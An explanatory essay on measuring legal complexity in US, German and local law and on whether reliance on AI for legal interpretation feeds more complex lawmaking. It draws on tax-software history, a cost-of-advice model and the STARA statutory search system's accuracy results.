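# Legal Complexity and the Delegation of Legal Interpretation to AI

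## What makes a body of law complex, and has it become more so?

Legal complexity is the difficulty of finding, reading, connecting and applying the law that governs a situation. People have long complained about it. More recently, judges, government agencies, companies and private citizens have begun putting legal questions to large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and write prose or code. Some governments also now write parts of their law as programs a computer can run. Someone who acts on a machine's interpretation of the law without forming their own has delegated the interpretation to the machine. Complex law may encourage people to delegate in this way, and their doing so may in turn make the law more complex. But law can be complex in several ways, and software is good at dealing with only some of them.

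### Some legal vocabulary

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A regulation is a binding rule that a government department or agency issues under authority from the legislature. For example, a statute might require an environmental agency to keep rivers fit for fish, and the agency's regulation would then set how much dissolved oxygen the water must contain. Case law consists of court decisions, which in countries such as the United States and Britain bind lower courts in later cases. The United States Code contains the general and permanent federal statutes. The Code of Federal Regulations, which is much longer, contains the federal agencies' regulations. States, counties and cities have their own codes.

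Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, specifies in advance what the law requires, while a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves that to be decided when someone applies it to a particular case.

Applying a law can involve several different tasks. Suppose a town bans vehicles from going faster than 20 km/h on a shared path and fines offenders 10 euros for every km/h above that, and a police officer stops a woman on an electric scooter. Whether the scooter is a "vehicle" is a question of legal interpretation, which is working out what the text means. How fast she was going is a question of fact, and multiplying the excess by ten is calculation. Computers have done such calculations for decades without anyone thinking they had taken over the job of a judge, and the argument about delegation is about interpretive questions, such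 as whether a scooter is a vehicle.

### Five kinds of complexity

Volume is the most obvious source of legal complexity. *Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021) counted 84.3 million words of US federal regulation at the end of 2019. Reading them at 250 words a minute, forty hours a week, would take about two years and eight months, and a fair amount of the regulation would change in that time.

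A short provision can be hard to use if it refers the reader to other provisions, so the density of cross-references adds to complexity separately from length. In *Measuring the Complexity of the Law*, Katz and Bommarito (2013) mapped the citations within the United States Code. The longest chain took thirty-two steps, from a section on shipping to one on agriculture.

A law can be hard to compute even if it is short and has no cross-references. For example, a housing benefit might shrink as income rises, while the definition of income includes part of the benefit. Even if every word is clear, the claimant has to repeat the calculation several times before the result settles.

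Vagueness can make even a short rule with no arithmetic hard to apply. Two honest judges applying the rule "drive with reasonable care" can disagree about whether a driver who glanced at a map broke it. Careful drafting reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it, because general words always leave some borderline cases unclear. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of language "open texture".

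Law is also more complex when more authorities govern the same activity. Someone who wants to rent out the flat above a garage may be subject to a state statute, a county ordinance and a city zoning code. Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026), in *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*, point out that it is often unclear in the abstract which of these controls, and that the answer can change with the subject.

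Software handles volume, explicit cross-references and computation well, and search tools, hyperlinks and spreadsheets did much of this before LLMs existed. It handles overlap only in part. A program can find every text that might apply, but choosing the one that controls requires a legal judgement about which government had the power to decide. Software can't resolve vagueness by lookup or computation, because the text contains no finished answer. An LLM can propose a reading of "reasonable care", quite possibly a good one, but anyone who accepts it is accepting an interpretation.

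### Measuring complexity, and mostly measuring size

In *Measuring, Monitoring, and Managing Legal Complexity*, Ruhl and Katz (2015) argue that showing the US tax code is too complex requires both a way to measure its complexity and some idea of how complex it should be. They argue that compliance costs are not enough to settle the question, because Greeks reportedly spend little time and money complying with their tax law, but that does not make the law simple.

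The right amount of legal complexity probably isn't zero. Kaplow (1995) describes the trade-off in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules*. A more complex rule can distinguish between kinds of behaviour that have different consequences, and so control them better. But it is also harder for people to understand before they act and for courts to apply afterwards, and some people will decide that learning it isn't worth the effort.

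Katz and Bommarito built the best-known measure of legal complexity. They use three features to estimate how hard it would be for a reader to learn enough from a text to decide whether to comply with it. They do this for each title of the United States Code (one of its fifty or so top-level subjects, such as customs duties).

- For structure, they draw the title as a tree, with chapters branching into sections and sections into subsections, and record the number of branching points and their average depth.
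- For interdependence, they count citations and work out the net flow between a title and the others.
- For language, they use Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory of how varied a text is.

The entropy of a text is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the text that word k takes up. A text that repeated a single word would score 0. A text that used eight different words equally often would score 3. The more varied the wording, the more concepts the reader presumably has to pick up. Katz and Bommarito then rank the titles on each feature and average the ranks.

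A ranking of this sort can show that one title is harder than another, but not that either is too hard. A more awkward problem is that most of the measures rise and fall with size. *Measuring the Complexity of Dutch Legislation* (van den Belt and Prakken) applied the same framework to 1,120 Dutch acts and found that an act's structural size correlated at 0.98 with its number of words, 0.93 with its word entropy and 0.92 with its total citations, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A standard readability score, which depends on the length of sentences and words, barely correlated with size (−0.11). So a good part of what appear to be separate measurements mostly reflects the length of the act. The study left out vagueness for lack of time.

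### Two decades of growth in the United States and Germany

Coupette and colleagues tracked federal statutes and regulations in both countries from 1998 to 2019. The cross-references in the table link sections of statutes to other sections of statutes, or sections of regulations to other sections of regulations.

| | Words 1998 | Words 2019 | Growth | References 1998 | References 2019 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
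| US statutes | 15.2m | 21.4m | 41% | 80,100 | 112,100 | 40% |
| US regulations | 43.9m | 84.3m | 92% | 134,600 | 348,400 | 159% |
| German statutes | 5.0m | 7.7m | 54% | 86,400 | 144,600 | 67% |
| German regulations | 3.9m | 5.4m | 39% | 33,500 | 47,100 | 41% |

Everything grew, but the number of references per thousand words changed less uniformly. US statutes had 5.3 in 1998 and 5.2 in 2019, so by this count the Code got longer without becoming more interconnected. US regulations went from 3.1 to 4.1, a rise of about a third. German statutes were far denser to begin with, at 17.3, and reached 18.8. This fits an earlier finding by several of the same researchers in *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (2020) that drafters mostly handled growth by adding chapters, sections and subsections in the US, and by adding links between provisions in Germany.

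Coupette and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of navigating the law also grows more slowly than the raw number of references suggests, because the references are concentrated on a few sections. For example, 2,719 other sections cited the US provision on public access to agency records in 2019. A reader who has learned that provision doesn't have to learn it again for each section that cites it.

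Their data omit court decisions, so a ruling that changed the meaning of an important section would not change any number in the table. The data also omit all state and local law. References to a whole chapter, or to an act by its popular name, are common in US regulations, but these are left out too.

*A Century of Evolution* (Jeong, Holehouse and colleagues, 2025) traces the United States Code back to 1926 and finds steady growth in words and an increasingly dense network of citations between titles. Headers, historical notes and records of revision make up about 54% of the words in an average title, so a raw word count more than doubles the apparent amount of law. However, the paper also finds that the Code's normalised entropy has fallen over the decades, meaning that its wording has become more uniform, which would make it simpler by Katz and Bommarito's measure. This is weak evidence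 of simplification, because longer texts tend to repeat themselves more and some of the fall may come from growth alone.

### Counting commands

Most of the words in a regulation do not oblige anyone to do anything, so RegData, a dataset of US federal regulation, counts words and phrases that signal a required or prohibited activity. QuantGov's *RegData 5.0 User Guide* calls these regulatory restrictions and says the dataset also estimates which industries each regulation affects. McLaughlin (2026), in *Can Trump’s Regulatory Reforms Be Measured?*, uses five such terms: "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited".

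McLaughlin applied the count to the first year of Donald Trump's second term, when the administration was trying to make large cuts to regulation. The *Regulatory Reform Report* from OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, lists 646 deregulatory actions and 5 significant regulatory ones in fiscal year 2025. Only 218 of the 646 changed the Code of Federal Regulations. By McLaughlin's count, the code lost 0.57% of its words and 0.87% of its restrictions over the year.

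That gap doesn't show that the official count is false or that the reforms were trivial. McLaughlin himself thinks no single measure is enough. Agencies can change a great deal through guidance letters, inspections and penalties without changing the text. Restriction counts also ignore the size of a duty, so a duty to keep a receipt and a duty to build a water treatment plant each count as one "must". Text can even grow as burdens shrink. An exemption may relieve thousands of firms, but it adds a paragraph that anyone checking whether they qualify has to read.

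### The law below the federal level

Federal law is the best-measured layer of American law but a fairly small share of it. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) reports 3.0 billion characters of state statutes, 1.8 billion of state regulations, and 49 million for the United States Code. The federal figure looks too low, because the 21.4 million words that Coupette and colleagues counted could not fit into 49 million characters. At six characters a word, their count makes state statutes just over twenty times as long as federal ones, not about sixty times as the published figures imply. No one has to obey the laws of all fifty states at once, but a company that sells nationwide comes close.

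Until recently, researchers could count very little of city and county law. The codes are public, but they are scattered across commercial websites designed for reading in a browser, and no central list shows which site hosts which code. Peskoff and colleagues collected the codes of 9,239 cities and counties, about seven million pages, and used AI to turn the page images into text. The version they released, LOCUS, contains 2,211,516 passages, which are chunks of text rather than separate enactments. It covers 2,309 of the country's 3,144 counties and keeps only one code for each, either the county's own or its largest city's, whichever is longer.

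Peskoff and colleagues tried to score laws by opacity rather than size. They define opacity as how hard it is for an ordinary person to tell what a passage requires. They had a small OpenAI model make 200,000 pairwise comparisons among 10,000 sampled passages, and converted the results into ratings with a system for ranking players by skill. They then trained a smaller model to predict the rating of every other passage. County codes were rated more opaque than city codes. Florida's rating was more than twice that of any other state, but the scale is centred on the average passage and has no true zero, so the ratio should not be taken literally. Another of their scales, enforcement discretion, is higher when the conditions that trigger a law are vague and officials may choose whom to pursue. It comes closer to measuring vagueness than anything in the other datasets.

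The trained models reproduce the ratings well, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.94, but the ratings are themselves a model's estimates of what people would find hard. Peskoff and colleagues say that lawyers and judges would ideally evaluate the labels, but this hasn't happened yet. LOCUS is also a single snapshot, so it cannot show a trend, and its creators state that it doesn't determine which layer of government controls a given question.

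### Has the law become more complex?

Federal law in both countries has grown in volume and in its total number of cross-references, but the density of cross-references has clearly increased only in US regulations. None of these datasets measures vagueness, computational difficulty or overlapping authority over time, so they don't support a confident claim that law as a whole has become more complex.

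Growth has also slowed. The number of chapters, sections and other units in the United States Code rose by about 4% a year until 2010 and by about 2% a year after that. US agencies also issue fewer new rules than they used to. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Numbers of rules and page counts in the Federal Register*, from an advocacy group that campaigns against regulation, gives an average of 4,596 final rules a year in the 1990s and 3,248 in 2024, though the group suspects that individual rules have become longer. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) puts the 2025 total at 2,441. It also reports that the Code of Federal Regulations grew by 1.3% to 190,627 pages, while McLaughlin's count shows a fall in the number of words. Two respectable measures of the same code can therefore disagree about whether it grew, although the periods here may not match exactly and page counts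 depend on layout.

### Why law accumulates

Ruhl and Katz warn that very little solid evidence shows what causes legal complexity, so the usual explanations are best treated as plausible but mostly untested.

New problems bring new law. Jeong and colleagues note that "cybersecurity", "data breach" and "genetic information" entered the United States Code in the 2000s, and that the title once called "Surety Bonds" became "Domestic Security" after the attacks of September 2001. Sometimes a legislature adds law because another authority requires it. Germany's Securities Trading Act grew sevenfold between 1998 and 2019, and one of its sharpest jumps came when the legislature wrote European Union transparency requirements into it.

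Politics also makes law more detailed, because legislators often win a reluctant colleague's vote by adding an exception, a threshold or a delay. *Fragmented Political Structures and Fragmented Law*, an essay comparing countries, lists several conditions that favour complex legislation, including divided institutions, unstable coalitions and legislators' lack of trust in the agencies and courts that will apply their laws. Without that trust, legislators try to settle every case beforehand in rules, instead of enacting a standard and leaving the rest to officials and judges. The essay quotes the legal scholar Peter Schuck's warning that law only experts can read may "mystify and alienate lay citizens". It argues that complexity is hard to avoid because law reflects complicated lives and democratic bargaining, although some countries manage with less of it than others.

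Few people push for repeal. Those who benefit from a provision will object to losing it, while the gain from deleting an obsolete one is spread so thinly that hardly anybody will campaign for it. McLaughlin's list of deletions includes a part of the Code of Federal Regulations that consisted entirely of a cross-reference to rules elsewhere, and which remained until the deregulation drive. Deliberate tidying can reduce complexity, as it did in Germany, where federal law shrank between 2005 and 2006 on every measure Coupette and colleagues used (words, structure and references). They attribute this to eight statutes that parliament passed in 2006 to tidy up the others. But by 2019 German statutes were still more than 50% longer than in 1998.

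## Do complex law and machine interpretation feed each other?

Several writers suspect that complex law and reliance on machines reinforce each other. Step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. The law that binds people and firms has outgrown their ability to read and apply it.
2. Machines can read and apply it more cheaply than people can.
3. People therefore consult machines instead of reading the law or paying a lawyer to read it.
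4. Voters and firms then complain less about complicated law, so lawmakers feel less pressure to keep it simple.
5. Lawmakers write more law, or write it in more detail, which makes step 1 worse.

The essay *The New Complexity Trap* (2026) states the whole loop, while most other writers defend only some of the steps. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) expects AI to make complying with regulation very cheap, and warns that legislators who know this may write laws "beyond human comprehension". He presents this as a danger they can avoid, and asks them to keep regulation at a human scale even when machines could handle more. Tim Paul, quoted by the web specialist Hidde de Vries, puts step 4 in general terms: "handling complexity isn't the same as reducing it". As people get better at handling complexity, they will tolerate more of it, so it is likely to grow.

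### Cheaper compliance and more law

*AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* (Chang, 2026) gives a fuller account of steps 4 and 5. Compliance costs used to restrain legislators, who had to weigh a new duty against the trouble it would cause. If AI removes most of that trouble, it removes the restraint too. Chang also lists pressures, independent of AI, that keep existing rules in place. Firms that have already paid for a compliance system may prefer to keep rules that newcomers still have to pay to meet. Agencies resist simplification that would shrink their authority, and legislators tend to add new requirements on top of old ones.

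The title refers to William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led England to burn more coal. Economists use "rebound" to mean the share of a saving that is lost to extra use. Chang reports that for energy the total rebound among individual consumers and firms is typically 20 to 40%, before counting effects on the wider economy, and that a rebound above 100%, where total use rises, may be rare. Urban highways come close to 100%, since traffic grows almost in proportion to new capacity.

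These figures matter for the loop because more law doesn't always mean more work. Suppose AI halves the effort of dealing with a page of law and legislators respond by writing 30% more pages. The total effort is then 65% of what it was (0.5 × 1.3), so people with AI tools are still better off. But anyone who reads the law unaided has 30% more to read and a stronger reason to switch to a machine. So the loop could make people more dependent on machines without making compliance more work for those who use them. Nobody has yet measured the rebound for law.

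Chang's historical parallel is the Clean Air Act. As pollution-control equipment improved and got cheaper, US regulators set stricter standards and covered more pollutants. The 1990 amendments ran to 328 pages and were far more complex than the original 1970 statute. This is decent evidence that law expands when compliance gets cheaper. It's weaker evidence about AI, because better equipment makes it cheaper to cut emissions but doesn't help anyone understand the statute. Congress was also responding to problems such as acid rain, which may justify the added length.

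### More intricate statutes from the drafting side

In *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) reach step 5 differently. They argue that American legislators already want more detailed statutes than their staff can write, and that AI will write them.

Much of the demand for detailed law comes from distrust between the branches of government. Sanders and Schneier cite research on federal bills enacted between 1993 and 2014, which measured complexity by how precisely Congress specified which agencies and officials would share the power to carry out a policy. Significant laws passed when different parties controlled Congress and the White House were 65% more complex than similar laws passed when one party controlled both. Gridlock adds to the demand, because legislators and lobbyists who expect only one bill on a subject in a generation try to get everything into it. In June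 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine, which had given agencies broad power to fill gaps in statutes, so Congress now has to be more explicit about what it wants or whom it is empowering.

A shortage of skilled drafting has limited the supply of complex law. State legislatures with few resources copy the most text from other states and from model bills that lobbyists write. Sanders and Schneier expect one AI tool to do roughly the work of several extra staff in a legislative office, at far lower cost. It could draft on many subjects at once and fill in more detail on each. Legislators can use it without changing any procedure or telling anyone. In 2023, legislators in a Brazilian municipality passed a law without knowing that ChatGPT had written it.

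AI drafting could lengthen statutes even if no citizen ever asked a machine about the law, so evidence that it does would not show that public reliance on AI lengthens them too. Some of the detail might also only move from agency regulations into statutes, in which case a company that has to comply may face about as much law as before. Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that Congress often has good political reasons to stay vague and leave hard decisions to others, and that AI can catch inconsistencies and make drafting clearer.

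Their prediction is testable in principle, because American state legislatures will adopt drafting tools at different times. Researchers could check whether a state's bills become more complex soon after its legislature adopts the tools, compared with bills in states that have not yet adopted them.

### Other reasons to ask a machine

Step 3 depends on people turning to machines because the law is complex, but they also have other reasons. One is the price of lawyers. Chang cites an estimate that 92% of the civil legal problems of low-income Americans get inadequate help or none. A tenant might ask a chatbot what an eviction notice means because a lawyer costs $250 an hour, even if the law on eviction notices is fairly simple. A judge with four hundred pending cases might want summaries of easy filings as much as of hard ones. Some people who could look up the answer themselves will ask a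 machine because it takes ten seconds.

Tax filing shows how hard it is to separate these motives. In *Rising Income Tax Complexity*, Benzarti and Wallossek (2023) asked 796 American taxpayers how they spent their time on their taxes. Those who filed for themselves spent an average of 2.2 hours using software, 1.4 hours looking for receipts and forms, and only 0.8 hours learning about tax law. Software might mostly save clerical work, or taxpayers might spend so little time on the law because the software handles it for them.

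Better evidence would come from cases where one cause changes and the others stay the same. If a free legal advice office opens in a town and residents ask chatbots fewer questions about tenancy, then price was a large part of the reason they used chatbots. If a court hires more clerks and its judges use AI less, that suggests caseload was a reason. If a legislature simplifies a housing benefit and claimants stop asking chatbots about it but ask about other benefits as often as before, complexity was probably the reason. Ohm, Chang, and Sanders and Schneier make no such comparison.

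The causes also overlap, because complicated law takes lawyers longer, which is one reason they are expensive. A tenant who can't afford advice may therefore be suffering indirectly from complexity. Cheap AI may not lower the price of advice much. In *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue against assuming that it will.

These rival explanations challenge only the first half of the loop, in which complex law leads people to use machines. Even if everybody used machines purely for convenience, legislators might notice that nobody minded complicated law any more, and write more of it. But simplifying the law would then do little to bring people back to reading it, because its complexity wasn't the reason they stopped.

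### When a more complex rule is worth having

If law grows because legal advice has become cheap, it may be better law. Kaplow's model shows when this is so, by setting the benefit of controlling behaviour against the burden of learning the rules.

Suppose a workshop owner would gain 50 from discharging a batch of waste water into a river. The discharge will do harm of either 20 or 100, depending on the chemical in it. The two are equally likely, and she can't tell which applies without looking into the chemical and the regulations.

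A simple rule charges everyone a flat fee of 60, the average harm. Since the owner gains only 50, she never discharges. This prevents the harmful discharges, but it also prevents the mild ones, which would have been worth 50 at a cost of only 20. A more complex rule charges a fee equal to the actual harm. An owner who knows which case applies will go ahead when the harm is 20 and hold back when it is 100. The fee itself cancels out, because the state receives what she pays. So compared with the flat fee, the average gain to society is

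½ × (50 − 20) + ½ × 0 = 15

Suppose it costs c to find out which case applies. The complex rule is then worth 15 − c, so it is worthwhile only if c is below 15. If c is higher, the owner won't find out. She will expect an average fee of 60 and stay out of the river, as she did under the simple rule, so the extra detail has no effect.

Cheaper advice can therefore make a complex rule worth having. If a lawyer charges 20 for the answer, the owner ignores the distinction. If a machine provides the answer for 1, the complex rule produces a gain of 14. A legislature may therefore be right to write more detailed rules after the price of advice falls.

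But the machine may be wrong. Suppose it gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever chemical is in the water. When the harm is really 20, a wrong answer makes the owner give up a gain of 30. When it is really 100, a wrong answer leads her to discharge, for a net loss of 50. The complex rule is now worth

½(1 − e) × 30 − ½e × 50 − c = 15 − 40e − c

At c = 1, the gain is positive only while e is below 0.35. A lawyer who charged 10 and was never wrong would leave a gain of 5, so the machine does better only if it is wrong less than 22.5% of the time. Errors reduce the gain sharply because a mistaken "go ahead" does more damage than a mistaken "don't".

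In this model, as Kaplow (1997) explains in *General Characteristics of Rules*, people with little to gain from an act will tend to forgo it, people with a great deal to gain will tend to go ahead, and those in between will look up the rule. In the workshop example, if reliable advice costs 10, owners look up the rule when the discharge is worth between 40 and 80 to them. If it costs 1, the range widens to between 22 and 98. Cheaper advice can therefore lead people to learn detailed law that they would otherwise have ignored. Heavy spending on compliance does not prove that the rules are too complex, because much of it may come from people for whom the detail is worth learning.

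Kaplow lists several conditions under which private and public incentives differ. Officials may apply the rule wrongly, people may misjudge the value of information, and some will use what they learn to get around the law. A chatbot's confident prose may make people misjudge information more, since those who overestimate an answer's reliability will act on it too often. Where people report their own conduct, as in tax, some will also pay for advice solely to decide how best to describe what they have already done.

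Two other omissions matter more for the loop. The model treats each rule in isolation, while the cost of understanding a real provision depends on how much other law surrounds it. It also identifies the best rule but doesn't explain why legislators would choose it. Legislators who add detail because nobody will object may be adding rules that bring no gain of 15 to offset their cost.

### Tax software as a test

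American taxpayers handed much of their tax preparation to computers long before LLMs existed, so the income tax offers a test of this feedback loop. Zelenak (2010) argues in *Complex Tax Legislation in the TurboTax Era* that the difficulty of calculating taxes by hand used to restrain Congress from making tax law more complex, and that software such as TurboTax removed this restraint.

The restraint applied whether or not taxpayers hired help. People who filled in their own returns would have protested against long calculations, and those who paid a preparer would have protested against the higher bill for the preparer's extra time. Even the big preparation firms might have struggled to find enough staff who could do the arithmetic. Software does a long calculation almost as easily as a short one, so extra calculation no longer means more effort or a higher price.

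Tax preparation moved quickly to computers. Taxpayers and preparers used computers to prepare 13% of individual returns in 1987, 67% in 1997 and 89% in 2006. H&R Block, the industry's largest firm, did not use preparation software until 1990 and had completed the switch by 1993.

Over roughly the same period, two kinds of computationally difficult provision came to affect far more people. One was the alternative minimum tax, or AMT, which Congress designed to stop rich people from using deductions and credits to avoid tax. Taxpayers calculate their ordinary tax, then a second tax under rules that disallow many deductions. If the second is higher, they also pay the difference. The original version of the tax applied to 20,000 people in 1970. The number paying the AMT rose from 1.3 million in 2001 to 4.0 million in 2005.

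Zelenak traces most of that increase to the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, which lowered the ordinary tax but not the AMT. A couple might have owed $35,000 under the ordinary rules and $34,000 under the alternative ones, and so paid no AMT. If a tax cut then reduced their ordinary tax to $31,000 and left the alternative tax unchanged, they would owe $3,000 of AMT and lose most of their cut. Many of the people affected were comfortable but not very rich. By 2006, about 70% of the value of the deductions and exemptions disallowed under the AMT came from deductions for state and local taxes, which have little to do with aggressive tax avoidance.

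The other kind of provision was the phase-out, which reduces a tax benefit as income rises. An early example was the earned income tax credit of 1975. A worker who earned $4,000 got a $400 credit, which fell by 10 cents for each additional dollar earned and reached zero at $8,000. A single phase-out is fairly easy to follow, but Congress kept adding more, and their income ranges overlapped. Congress added the most in 1997, when it created a child tax credit, two education credits, a deduction for student loan interest and two kinds of savings account, each with its own phase-out. By the 2006 tax year, phase-outs affected more than 70 million of 138 million returns.

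#### How far the evidence goes

Zelenak concedes that it would "probably be impossible to prove" that software caused any of this. Congress might have enacted finer distinctions anyway because it decided that fairness required them. But he thinks his own explanation is simpler, and he doubts it is a coincidence that two-thirds of returns were already prepared by computer in the year Congress enacted so many phase-outs.

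Some of his evidence supports him. In 1998 Congress ordered regular analyses of how complex the tax laws were. In its first report, in 2000, the tax agency named the alternative minimum tax (AMT) as one of three main sources of complexity, and in 2001 congressional staff warned that the proposed tax cuts would subject another 18 million returns to the AMT by 2010. Congress passed the cuts anyway, knowing about the complexity and evidently not expecting to suffer for it.

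Other facts he reports fit less well. Congress slowed down on phase-outs after 1997, even though software use kept rising. In 2001 it voted to repeal two prominent phase-outs, slowly and temporarily, and congressional staff recorded that it considered them unnecessarily complex. Some other provisions, such as deductions that start only above a certain share of income, are about as hard to compute as phase-outs but did not multiply. Zelenak argues that these provisions were poor tools for raising taxes quietly or aiming new benefits at people on low and middle incomes, which is what Congress wanted to do. That explanation is sensible, but it implies that software only removed an obstacle and that Congress still needed a reason to add complexity.

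The history of the AMT is similar. Inflation would have pushed more than 30 million taxpayers into it if Congress had not kept passing temporary "patches" that raised the exempt amount. Software would have easily calculated their bills, but they would still have had to pay them, and people can object to a tax bill without understanding how software calculated it.

Easier calculation has sometimes improved the law too. US tax authorities once let people calculate loan interest with the Rule of 78s, an easy but inaccurate shortcut. Hewlett-Packard released a popular financial calculator in 1982, and the next year the authorities withdrew the shortcut for most purposes, saying it did not reflect the true cost of borrowing. Zelenak doubts the timing was a coincidence. However, he could not find one compelling example of a good tax rule that was still impractical for lack of software.

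#### What taxpayers lost

Zelenak argues that difficult tax calculations are a problem even if computers do them, because taxpayers no longer know how the government arrives at their bill and so can't judge whether they or their neighbours are paying a fair amount. He calls this "taxation without comprehension" and considers it as hostile to democracy as taxation without representation.

It also defeats some of the law's purposes. A tax incentive works only if people can predict what it will do for them. Congress offered a tax credit to people who bought hybrid cars, but for a time buyers who fell under the AMT could not claim it, and many could only find that out when they did their taxes the following year. Other buyers might have ignored the credit because they wrongly feared that the AMT applied to them.

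A columnist at the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, made a similar complaint after finishing a 59-page return for 2011. The columnist wrote that software protects taxpayers from complexity and politicians from the consequences of creating it, and proposed banning tax software and paid preparers for a year to see what would happen.

Zelenak's case is mainly about calculation. Software did little to reduce the burden of keeping records, and it could not remove real doubt about what a provision meant. If LLMs relax a restraint on lawmakers, it is more likely to be on the length of laws and the number of interacting rules, and perhaps on vagueness, than on calculation. The tax example suggests that Congress may use such freedom when it has a reason to, but it can't show how much freedom LLMs would provide.

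### Tax law after 2006

Congress eventually cut back the AMT, which suggests that software had not removed all resistance to complexity. The Arca Labs' *Alternative Minimum Tax (AMT) 2026* reports that a 2012 act permanently tied the exempt amount to inflation, which ended the yearly patches. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 made a much bigger change. According to Tax Policy Center's *How did the TCJA change the AMT?*, the number of people paying the tax fell from more than 5 million in 2017 to about 200,000 in 2018.

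Congress did this mainly by raising the AMT exemption and the income at which it starts to shrink. The Tax Policy Center's *Fixing The TCJA* reports that the exemption for a couple rose from about $84,000 to $109,400, and the income threshold rose from $160,900 to $1 million. The 2017 act also removed or limited several ordinary deductions and exemptions that the AMT had disallowed, so the two tax calculations differed less. The AMT changes cost an estimated $637 billion over ten years.

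So lawmakers can relieve millions of people of a complicated tax even when nearly everyone has software to deal with it. That counts against a strict version of the loop, in which complexity only rises. But Congress left the AMT in the tax code, with its separate definitions and its own phase-out. The number of people affected fell by about 96%, but a measure of complexity based on the text of the law would have shown little of that improvement.

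The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 simplified tax law in some ways and complicated it in others. It created several new deductions with phase-outs, including one of up to $6,000 for people aged 65 and over. According to an accounting firm's summary (Beachlife CPA, 2025), this deduction shrinks by 6% of income above $75,000, or above $150,000 for a couple filing jointly. A single person therefore loses all of it at $175,000. Phase-outs like this spread in the 1990s, and software handles the new ones just as easily.

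The same act increased the standard deduction, a fixed sum that people can subtract from their income in place of individual expenses. The IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions* lists it as $31,500 for a couple filing jointly in 2025. Kaplow counts the standard deduction among the most obvious simplifying devices in American tax law, because people who take it don't have to add up those expenses.

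The act also widened the AMT somewhat again. CPA Practice Advisor explains that from 2026 the exemption starts to shrink at $500,000 of income for single people and $1 million for couples, down from $626,350 and $1,252,700 in 2025, and it shrinks twice as fast. Accounting Today's *'Stealth' tax is back* notes that this will catch more high earners, but far fewer people than would have been subject to the tax if Congress had let the 2017 changes expire. The Tax Policy Center had estimated that 7.6 million people would be subject to it in 2026 in that case.

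Meanwhile the tax code as a whole kept growing. Benzarti and Wallossek estimate that its word count rose by about 70% between 2006 and 2023. Computers already produced 89% of returns in 2006, so the growth can't simply track the spread of software. It could still reflect a Congress that no longer worried about complexity, or equally the ordinary pressures that make law accumulate. Tax codes also grew in France, Germany, Switzerland, Canada and Morocco. Comparing when each country's taxpayers adopted software with when its tax code grew would be a better test than the American history alone.

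The survey also casts some doubt on step 4, the idea that people stop complaining once a machine does the work. Most respondents said that filing had become more complicated since they first did it, and 46% chose the most extreme answer in favour of simplification. The sample came from an online platform and contained a far larger share of people who file for themselves than the population does, so it probably over-represents software users. According to step 4, software should have made these people indifferent to complexity, but they still noticed and disliked it. However, when Benzarti and Wallossek asked whether they would pay for a simpler system, respondents split about evenly between very willing and not willing at all.

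## Could AI make the law simpler instead?

An AI that can read a whole legal code could help people shorten it as well as cope with it. Obsolete and duplicate provisions often survive because nobody has time to look for them. If AI makes them quick to find, legislatures could start deleting law faster than they add it, and complexity would fall even as people relied more on machines. This possibility is the most serious objection to the feedback loop argument, and American city, state and federal governments have now tried using AI to find provisions to cut.

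### How a statutory search works

In 1982 the US Justice Department set out to count the federal crimes. After two years its lawyers could only roughly estimate that there were about 3,000. Lawyers call this sort of project a statutory survey, a list of every provision in a code that bears on some question. In *What Is the Law?*, Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025) describe the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), a system they built at Stanford University's RegLab to produce such surveys.

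Keyword search does this job badly, partly because many provisions make no sense alone. One item in the United States Code consists of a sentence fragment about cost savings from moving staff "to the Corporation". A reader has to look further up to learn that the President must send Congress a reorganisation plan covering these savings, and has to find a definition elsewhere to learn which corporation it is. STARA gathers that context before it searches:

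1. It splits the code into its smallest numbered units, then merges or divides them into chunks of about 1,000 words. Provisions under 100 words often lacked context, and those over 2,000 were too complex for the model to process reliably.
2. It attaches to each chunk its place in the code, the definitions that apply there, the opening words of any list it belongs to, and any later text that qualifies it.
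3. The user describes what counts as a match, and an LLM expands the description into detailed criteria.
4. A broad keyword filter reduces the code to several thousand candidates.
5. An LLM compares each candidate with the criteria, marks it relevant or irrelevant, gives its reasons and extracts details such as the penalty for a crime.

The last step involves some legal interpretation. When San Francisco wanted a list of its commissions, for example, the model had to determine whether a "working group" met the city's definition of a commission, which had several exceptions.

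### How often STARA is right

Surani and colleagues measured recall, the share of relevant provisions the system finds, and precision, the share of its results that are relevant.

| Search | Already known | Newly found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections requiring reports to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| Federal criminal provisions | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

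These results are very good but somewhat uncertain. The researchers checked precision on 50 results per search, so 94% means 47 out of 50, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%. They measured recall against lists that people had already compiled, so a provision that both the earlier researchers and STARA's keyword filter missed would not count against STARA.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested STARA on a harder set of 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the fifty states. The answers came from a survey that takes federal attorneys more than six months each year. STARA agreed with the attorneys 83% of the time. Two commercial tools, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI, scored 64% and 58%. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%.

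Some of STARA's apparent mistakes were actually errors by the attorneys. It found five states with self-employment assistance laws or equivalent programmes that the official survey had missed. After correcting for such omissions, the researchers put its accuracy at 92%. However, they rechecked only the answers where STARA and the attorneys disagreed, so the correction could raise the score but hardly lower it. They also didn't recheck the commercial tools this way, so 83% is the fairer figure for comparing STARA with them.

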